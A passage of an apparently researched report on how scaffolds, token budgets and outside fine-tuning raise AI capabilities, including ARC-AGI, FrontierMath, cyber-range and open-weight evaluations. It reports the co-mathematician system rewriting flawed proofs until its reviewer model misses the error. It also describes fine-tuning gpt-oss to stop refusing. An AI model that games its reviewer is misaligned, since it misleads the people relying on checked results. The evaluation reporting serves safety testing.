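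More elaborate scaffolds have also raised the scores of weaker models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC Prize's leaderboard but, according to TNW, completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly the same result for Opus 5 with an open-source kit for building AI agents. The kit saves the game's history in a file that the model can search, and lets the model write scripts to test its ideas. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

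Tools and an external memory helped Opus 5 as much as the adapter helped Astra, if these results hold on hidden games. But the total of 25 games matches the number of public games, which developers can study while they build a harness, and Strands Agents reported its own result. The human testers also could not run code.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

A scaffold for mathematics produced a gain of similar size on a much harder kind of problem. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system for professional mathematicians, built from Gemini models without any special training. A coordinating program, run by a model, divides a project into parallel lines of work. In each line, the system can search the literature, write and run code, or send a proof to Gemini Deep Think, Google's version of Gemini for long reasoning. Other copies of the model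 review the results and return them for correction.

Epoch AI tested the system on the original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose final answers a program can check. The developers did not see the problems or watch the runs. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly uses, had solved 19 per cent on its own.

The two systems in this comparison had very different amounts of compute. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Python interpreter and a fixed token budget, whereas the co-mathematician could work for 48 hours on each problem with no limit on tokens. It could also call Deep Think and search the literature. Zheng and colleagues give no price, saying only that an attempt uses about as many model and tool calls as a long session of AI-assisted programming. The result therefore shows how much the whole system adds, but not how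 much of the gain comes from its organisation and how much from working longer. Running the same model in a simple loop with the co-mathematician's budget would have been a better comparison.

The reviewers are the weak point, as learned graders were in repeated sampling. When the system cannot repair a flawed proof, it sometimes rewrites the argument until the reviewer misses the error. At other times the reviewer keeps rejecting the work, and the revisions get worse. Zheng and colleagues describe the first problem as relatively rare. It matters more in open research than on a benchmark, where Epoch AI already knows the right answer.

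### How soon scaffold gains arrive

In recent cases, scaffold gains were reported much sooner after a model's release than in the early examples from the 2023 survey.

| Model and enhancement | Model released | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with verification | May 2020 | October 2021 | 17 months |
| GPT-3.5 with LATS | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 months |
| GPT-5.2 in Land's system | 11 December 2025 | Submitted 15 December 2025; announced 3 February 2026 | 4 days to submission |
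| Gemini 3.1 Pro in the AI co-mathematician | February 2026 | May 2026 | About 3 months |
| Claude Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness | July 2026 | By September 2026 | About 2 months or less |
| GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

Land could submit quickly because he had developed the method on earlier models during the autumn and only had to connect the new ones. The adapter's features were already part of OpenAI's products. In the earlier cases, researchers had to invent the method first. Once a scaffold exists, moving it to a new model can take days, so testers can include it when they test a model at release. The longer lags are a better guide to how long it may take someone to invent a new method.

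The table gives only the first striking result for each model, not the date when its gains stopped. Researchers usually move on to newer models, so there is little evidence about how far today's best scaffolds could improve a model from 2023.

### How much the next model absorbs

A later model can match an earlier model's scaffolded score without the scaffold, or improve so much that the scaffold no longer helps. The evidence for the first is strong. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Deep Think far outperformed the best earlier scaffolds on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq's scaffold then raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54.0 per cent at $30.57 a task. GPT-5.2, released within weeks, scored 52.9 per cent without a scaffold for about a sixteenth of the price. Land notes that models released after his submission had already narrowed his lead at a fraction of his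 cost.

The lead in mathematics lasted about four months. The co-mathematician scored 48 per cent in May 2026, and OpenAI reported 98 per cent for Astra in September. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly explain the 50-point gap.

It is less clear whether scaffolds stop helping as models improve. Land expects the difference between his system and its best single model to shrink. Chain-of-thought prompting has clearly become less useful, because developers now train models to reason at length without being prompted. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the newer model, Astra, clearly still benefited from scaffolding. It scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, well above the 38.3 per cent that Sol reached with retained reasoning and compaction, but those two features still added 37 points to Astra's score, compared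 with 25 to Sol's. The exact difference means little, because Sol played the public games and Astra the hidden ones.

The kind of help may explain the difference. Training can teach a model to reason without a prompt telling it to. Retained reasoning, however, gives the model information from earlier turns, which no amount of training can recover once the software has deleted it. Training also can't replace access to a literature search or a computer that can run code, though better models may need less elaborate instructions for using them.

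Absorption also doesn't reduce what the older model can do. It mainly removes the reason to use that model, since a customer who can buy a better one for $1.90 a task has little use for a scaffold that costs $30. The older model is still useful if the new one is unavailable, or if the new one's safeguards block a task that the older model's safeguards allow.

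## Larger token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

A safety tester has to decide how long a model may work on a task before the attempt counts as a failure. The limit can be set in tokens, turns (requests to the model), time or money, and it keeps tests affordable and comparable. According to AISI's March 2026 study *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the choice of limit rarely mattered until late 2025, because models lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from mistakes. With a larger budget, they mostly took longer to fail. Newer models make better use of the extra tokens, and the institute has since measured how much a low limit understates what models can do.

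### Fifty million tokens per attempt

For the March study, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private cybersecurity tests on models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model's context could hold that much text, so AISI used compaction, which summarises old context and also helped GPT-6 Astra with ARC-AGI-3. Irregular used a similar method.

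Both older and newer models improved with the larger budget, and the newer ones improved more. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and each doubling requires twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

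A single run was still cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few close to $100. Testing becomes expensive because it takes many runs. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's later suite would cost about $3,550 per model.

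To choose a limit, Irregular proposed looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of ten tasks:

| Limit per attempt | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| $5 | 5 | $45 | $9 |
| $20 | 6 | $115 | $19 |

Cost per success is high at very low token limits because almost every attempt stops too soon, and it rises again at very high limits because most of the money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong. It fell and then rose in this way on the difficult tasks in the March study. At the limit where cost per success is lowest, the model can still fail tasks it is able to solve, such as the sixth one here. An attacker with one valuable target might accept a higher cost per success, so a tester who stops at that limit could underestimate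 the risk.

The March study covered only cybersecurity, and its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also noted that results from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, suggested that the gains might not continue on all software engineering tasks.

### Seven benchmarks with the same simple scaffold

The next study went beyond cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. The oldest came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026. The models worked on five benchmarks:

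- TerminalBench 2.0: 86 tasks at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software
- FrontierMath: 12 public problems in advanced mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert questions from many fields, none of them multiple-choice
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, which another model grades against doctors' criteria

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier results from two of the institute's cyber tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network.

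The institute's researchers gave each model 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and summarised older context once the context passed 130,000 tokens. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software ended the attempt if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether it was right, which the paper calls oracle feedback. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. With five attempts per task in each condition, the five main benchmarks required nearly 24,000 runs.

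None of this changes a model's weights or requires a new invention, so the gains were available from the day of release.

The token limits count both what the model reads and what it writes, and the scaffold resends the accumulated context at every turn. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use up to 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. At that rate, 50 million tokens last about 800 turns, and most of those tokens are earlier text that the model rereads. AI companies usually charge much less for repeated text, which probably explains how a run of 50 million tokens could cost less than $60.

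### Gains beyond the usual limits

To see what ordinary tests miss, McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual limit with their own. Dividing the average gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two limits makes the benchmarks easier to compare:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
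| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 point |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The FrontierMath gain amounts to solving 1.4 more of the 12 problems. It also varied so much that the paper's reported margin, 11 points, is almost as large as the gain.

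Scores on TerminalBench rose little because the increase in its token limit was small. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and their rough rate of improvement per tenfold increase in tokens is close to the rate on FrontierMath. The figure of 7.3 million tokens is also high for a usual limit, because it corresponds to 3.3 hours, the longest time TerminalBench allows for any task. The median time limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks normally stop much earlier.

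On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because the questions depend on knowledge that more thinking doesn't supply, or because of a problem with the grader or the scaffold.

AISI's July summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25 per cent. This much larger gain is compatible with the June paper's gains of about 1 point or less, because the June measurements start at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after most of the improvement has happened.

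The July percentages also seem to be relative increases. On FrontierMath, the average score rose from about 51 to 62.5 per cent between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This 12-point rise is a relative increase of 23 per cent, close to the 22 per cent that AISI gives for mathematics and academic questions. Scores on the two programming benchmarks reached about 66 per cent, so a relative increase of 25 per cent would be about 13 points.

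The size of the hidden gain therefore depends on the test's token limit, which published results often omit. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Harder tasks and more consistent success

Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues measured three things separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve them. The paper's statistical fits give these changes from the oldest to the newest model, for tasks of average difficulty:

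| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Capture the flag | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

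Larger token budgets improved reach on every benchmark. In cybersecurity, mathematics and command-line work, reach improved most on the harder tasks, which a low token limit tends to cut off.

The efficiency figures are harder to interpret because each model's average covers only the tasks it can solve, and newer models solve harder ones. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40 per cent as many output tokens as the oldest. Newer models therefore also achieve more on a small budget, though some of the tasks they can solve require a larger one.

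Some declines don't show up in the averages. In July, AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester can also divide a fixed budget among several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that used the full budget with ten that each used a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

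| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget above which ten are better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

Answering an exam question takes few tokens, so even a tenth of the budget is enough for a serious attempt. Programming tasks and research-level mathematics take many steps, so short attempts run out of tokens before they finish. Separate attempts help on these tasks only once each has enough tokens to make substantial progress.

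The advantage of ten attempts was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt. That result comes from only 12 problems, so it is weak evidence on its own, but Opus 4.6 also did better with one long attempt on TerminalBench.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds limits to long attempts on a different kind of task, open-ended problems where a better answer is always possible. The quality of models' solutions improved quickly with more tokens at first and then more slowly, until a long attempt did worse than independent attempts with the same number of tokens. Human contestants in past competitions kept improving at an increasing rate. On such tasks, it makes sense to let each model attempt run until its progress slows and then start another.

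### What changes without an answer key

These scores depend on someone knowing the right answer. With oracle feedback, an attempt ends at the first correct submission. McFadyen and colleagues also counted an attempt without this feedback as a success if any submission was correct, even though the model wasn't told which one was. A user without an answer key would have to choose among the submissions.

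The institute also scored only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. In a small trial, having another model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

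Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

Without feedback, most attempts ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. This happened in at least 92 per cent of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used up their tokens. Some of the plateaus may therefore come from the simple way these tests prompt a model to try again. A scaffold that prompted the model to try new ideas might get better results with the same budget.

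The results carry over better to real use when the task itself shows whether an attempt succeeded. A programmer can run tests, and someone breaking into a computer system can see whether they have got in, so both have much the same information as a model with oracle feedback, but a doctor with a difficult case usually doesn't. Such feedback is most realistic in cybersecurity, but a model can fail hundreds of times in a test without consequences, whereas a real network's defenders might notice and respond.

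### Longer human tasks need more tokens

Longer tasks need larger token budgets, and the July summary gives a rough idea of how much larger. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software engineering tasks from METR, AISI found the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Tasks that take a person a minute used thousands of tokens, those that take an hour used millions, and those that take a week used billions.

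AISI describes this as a power law, in which one quantity grows as a fixed power of another, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The exponent fits the examples better if it describes human time as a power of tokens, rather than tokens as a power of human time. In the examples, tokens rise about a thousandfold, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. On the first reading, a task sixty times as long would need between 60 and 350 times as many tokens. On the second, it would need at most 60 times as many.

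An outside estimate supports this second reading. *Think Fast* (2026), which counts only reasoning tokens and uses different problems, finds that models use about 15 times as many tokens on problems that take humans ten times as long.

A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, so a model tested with a low limit can look incapable of long tasks when it only ran out of tokens. But individual tasks vary too much around the trend for it to set a budget for any one task, and the comparison can only include tasks that a model has solved.

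### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

The same effect changes a common measure of progress, the 80 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, explains how the institute estimates it for cybersecurity. Experts completed over a third of the tasks under timed conditions and estimated how long the rest would take. AISI gives each model 2.5 million tokens per task, deliberately keeping the limit low so that results stay comparable over time.

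In AISI's July analysis, the best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The best models' sevenfold increase from twenty times as many tokens fits the power law, which predicts an eightfold increase at an exponent of 0.7.

More tokens clearly help, but the evidence for a rise from 2 to 14 hours is weak. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, according to AISI's May report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of those six in every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth in every attempt without the limit. These results are hard to reconcile with a horizon of 2 hours at the low budget, so that figure must depend heavily on failures at shorter tasks and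 on the fitted curve. AISI also warned in May that success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon at all.

A separate study by the research firm Lyptus used a budget of 2 million tokens and a lower required success rate of 50 per cent. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a time horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

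A larger token budget also makes models appear to improve faster, because it lengthens newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'. If the factor were the same for every model, the trend would shift upwards but its slope would not change. Suppose the larger budget raises an older model's horizon from 10 to 20 minutes and a newer one's from 2 to 14 hours. The newer model's horizon is 12 times as long as the older one's at the small budget, or 3.6 doublings, and 42 times as long at the large budget, or 5.4 doublings, over the same period between releases.

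For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are much shorter than the 4.7 months AISI had estimated in February, partly because that estimate went back to late 2024. The steeper trend relies on the same long horizons that the suite can barely measure, so its slope is as uncertain as the 14-hour figure.

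### Simulated network attacks at up to 100 million tokens

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills separately, while The Last Ones combines 32 steps into one attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed with the 2.5 million that AISI uses to estimate time horizons.

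AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With 100 million tokens per attempt, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit, while older models gained much less from extra tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a later chart in which GPT-4o levels off early, while the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens.

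A month later, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier version, and a second simulation called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise on The Last Ones could be chance, but the success on Cooling Tower also suggests that the model had improved, so one model name can cover versions with different abilities. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version's average on The Last Ones levelled off within 100 million tokens, at a high level but short of full completion. The earlier version's rising curve therefore doesn't show that more tokens always help.

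Real networks would be harder to attack. In AISI's tests, the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but not that it could attack well-defended ones.

### MirrorCode: a budget for weeks of programming

The largest budgets so far come from MirrorCode, a programming benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI. Rein (2026) announced the first results in *MirrorCode* on 10 April. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its own work against a set of tests. The new program must pass every test, including hidden ones, which make up about a third of the total and prevent a model from simply storing the expected outputs.

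Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many programming benchmarks stop at about $1 to $10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR estimate that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 limit would have stopped the run after 4 per cent of the spending. The best versions of the rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests, so the model didn't strictly solve the task, but Epoch AI considers them nearly perfect.

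One run on a larger program lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's public leaderboard would have cut it off, since it allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days per attempt. Even with budgets this large, AI systems could not solve the hardest tasks as of July, when *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) covered the full benchmark.

The models may have seen the source code of some of the original programs during training, because it is public. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did seem to have memorised. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. MirrorCode also gives the model a finished program that behaves exactly as the new one should, which few programmers have. The model can compare its work with the original as often as needed, so the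 results show what a large budget achieves with a very good checker, and are weaker evidence about software that nobody has written before.

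## Open-weight models improved by others after release

A company that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how customers use it, block accounts, tighten its safeguards and withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that the company permanently loses these abilities once it publishes the weights. Anyone can copy the files, share them and run them on a private machine, where the developer can't see how the model is used or what results. These copies remain even if the original download page is taken down.

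Open weights also widen the range of possible improvements, because outsiders can train the model further without the developer's permission, using methods invented after its release. AISI counts the permanence of released weights as a benefit, since users get a dependable base that no company can change or retire, and they can adapt it without sending data to anyone. Because the weights remain available, safety testers cannot assume that the model will stop improving by any particular date.

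### How far post-training raises a base model

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the public record of such modifications to estimate how much a base model can gain. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which closed in March 2025, had scored thousands of open models on six benchmarks. Many were modified versions of the same few base models. For example, Mistral 7B came out in September 2023, and the data include 49 versions of it from the first three months of 2025. Zhang and colleagues added about 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were not on the leaderboard.

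For each benchmark, they plotted every post-trained model's score against the training compute of its base model. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of the models should fall below:

- limit(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀C))

Here C is the training compute of the base model, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, y₀ + L is the highest, and a and b set where and how steeply the curve rises. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which places the curve near the top of the data.

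The best score at each level of compute would be a less reliable guide, because it rises simply when more people try and a single suspicious result can determine it. For example, a version of the small Llama 3.2 1B model with "Benchmaxx" (slang for optimising a model for benchmark scores) in its name scored 48 per cent on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best version scored 8 per cent.

| Benchmark | Estimated limit at 10²⁴ operations | Gain from post-training | Limit in later periods |
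|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Large | Some change |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | Large | Rising |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 70.0% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 56.3% | Small | Stable |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 53.5% | Small | Stable |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4% | Small | Stable |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the limits moved by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods, fitting the curve to one period and checking it against the next. On the four stable benchmarks, at most about 4 per cent of the newer models exceeded the old limit, compared with an expected 2 per cent. In mathematics, newer models repeatedly exceeded the old limit. Each check compared only consecutive periods, so it could miss a slow drift, but the added models extend the comparison by a year. The leaderboard's limits still held for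 most of these models, with mathematics again the main exception.

For models released after the leaderboard closed, Zhang and colleagues also separated the mathematics results by whether the base model came from an old or a new family. Their summary of both groups is that the limit rose mainly for base models with a lot of training compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower compute. Later post-training therefore seems to have done little for small, old base models, even in mathematics, where it helps most.

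A second analysis in the same paper, by number of parameters instead of training compute, shows much larger gains. Between the start and end of the data, the estimated limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH Level 5 and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. These gains overstate how much any one base model improved, because they compare old models with new ones of the same size, and developers now train a model of a given size on far more text. Training data per active parameter has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

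Leaked test questions could also have raised the mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing 90 leading models' scores on a 2025 competition with their scores on older MATH problems, and found no clear inflation on the competition. The comparison can't detect inflation on MATH itself, because all 90 models came out after those problems were public.

For estimating risk, the curve's biggest weakness is that it describes what a competent modifier usually achieves. By design, it leaves out the top 2 per cent, where a single well-funded group would appear. It also covers only what people tried, so if nobody ran a long course of reinforcement learning on a 2023 model, the data can't show what effect it would have had. And because every model was tested with the same procedure, the limits don't include what a better scaffold or a larger token budget might add.

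### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers can also try to find a model's limit themselves before they publish the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models whose scores Ruiloba Portilla compared at different effort settings. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that earlier tests of open models mostly measured how often the released version refused harmful requests, although an attacker would modify it first. They therefore made versions that no longer refused, then trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

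They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a compute budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous compared with the roughly $294,000 DeepSeek spent on the added training for R1.

Wallace and colleagues mainly used o3 for comparison, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability in both fields. In OpenAI's safety framework, a model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To compare with what was already public, they used the open models DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version), Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

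In biology, the extra training raised the model's scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On OpenAI's tests, the trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one benchmark and lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a web browser.

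In cybersecurity, the gain from training on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools, so more specialised training could add little.

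More inference compute did not help much either. Voting among many answers brought no improvement in biology, and none of the other methods they tried in cybersecurity, including fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, added more than 4 points. They extrapolated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 per cent of the professional tasks at least once. They thought so many attempts might be feasible offline but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. The number looks less prohibitive now, because if each attempt took 100,000 tokens, 367 attempts would use 37 million tokens, well below the 100 million AISI has since allowed for one run of a simulated network attack.

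Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology but would not substantially advance it, and OpenAI published the weights in August 2025. The researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, and the other open models would probably also have scored higher with it, which if anything strengthens this conclusion.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release, under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval to publish the review. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight and partly addressed another, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI told METR it had internal thresholds for biology but did not disclose them.

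This gap is serious because the reassurance depends on o3 being safely below the High threshold. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. It fell short of experts on the fourth, which tested finding errors in protocols, and on a newer troubleshooting test. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far below the threshold the modified gpt-oss was.

### Whether one developer's test bounds later work

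The "worst case" found by a test of this kind is a lower bound on the true worst case, because a higher level of capability might still be possible. How close the two are depends on who else might try harder or know more. In August 2025, few outsiders could have matched OpenAI's training methods and knowledge of the model, which is a good reason to think the estimate was close for that year.

That reason weakens with time. Wallace and colleagues used basic scaffolds and small training sets with incomplete coverage, and they acknowledge that better scaffolds or additional pre-training might have raised the scores. Scaffolds have since become much better, as the ARC-AGI results show, and someone modifying gpt-oss later can train it on answers from much stronger models. The best teacher in the cybersecurity experiment was a precursor of o3. Training on its answers had no effect, which is some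 evidence against large gains from distillation, but only when the teacher is not far ahead of the student.

OpenAI's assumptions also left out the possibility that different groups would improve the model in stages. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from that version without paying for the retraining. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that others will make their own decisions about how to keep systems built on gpt-oss safe, and any legal duties on them would not make it possible to recall weights already published.

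Comparing each release with the open models already available can also let large increases build up over several releases. Suppose a developer considers a release acceptable if it scores no more than 3 points above the best existing open model. Ten such releases could raise the best open score by 30 points, even though each one met the standard. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They expected that, at the current pace, even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

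### The hardware needed for Kimi K3

The strongest open models are now so large that users need more than the weights to run them. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in the summer of 2026. An opinion piece in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argued that most consumers will never experience the model's full abilities because they lack the computing power to run it.

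The chipmaker AMD says the model's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter. It confirmed that the model runs on a single machine with eight of its MI355X chips. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the machine has 2.3 terabytes. Loading the files leaves about 0.7 terabytes for the text the model is working on. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour, the machine costs $32 an hour, or about $23,000 a month.

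At an assumed 100 tokens per second, such a machine would take 28 hours to write 10 million tokens in one continuous attempt, which would cost about $890 if nothing else were running. If the machine could handle 50 attempts at once at the same speed, each would cost about $18. The hardware therefore sets a high minimum cost, but anyone who can pay it can run parallel attempts cheaply.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. A common rule of thumb for adjusting all of a model's weights is 16 bytes per parameter. For Kimi K3, that comes to 45 terabytes, or about 160 of the same chips, which would cost roughly $460,000 a month at the same assumed rent. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less memory. These rough estimates suggest that hobbyists and small groups could not afford the hardware, but the attacker OpenAI imagined could.

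People who are happy with the published version don't need their own hardware, because hosting companies run open models for many customers and charge by the token. AISI estimates that one of its 100-million-token cyber runs costs $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The people who have to pay the full cost of hardware are mainly those who want to run a modified model or avoid a host that could monitor them. Even serious attacks may not require the largest budgets. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

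### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The usual measure of progress in open models is their lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI calculates this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average difference in score was 8 points.

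The length of the lag depends on the word "significantly". If an open model has to score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with, the lag becomes six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier.

| Source | Ability measured | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
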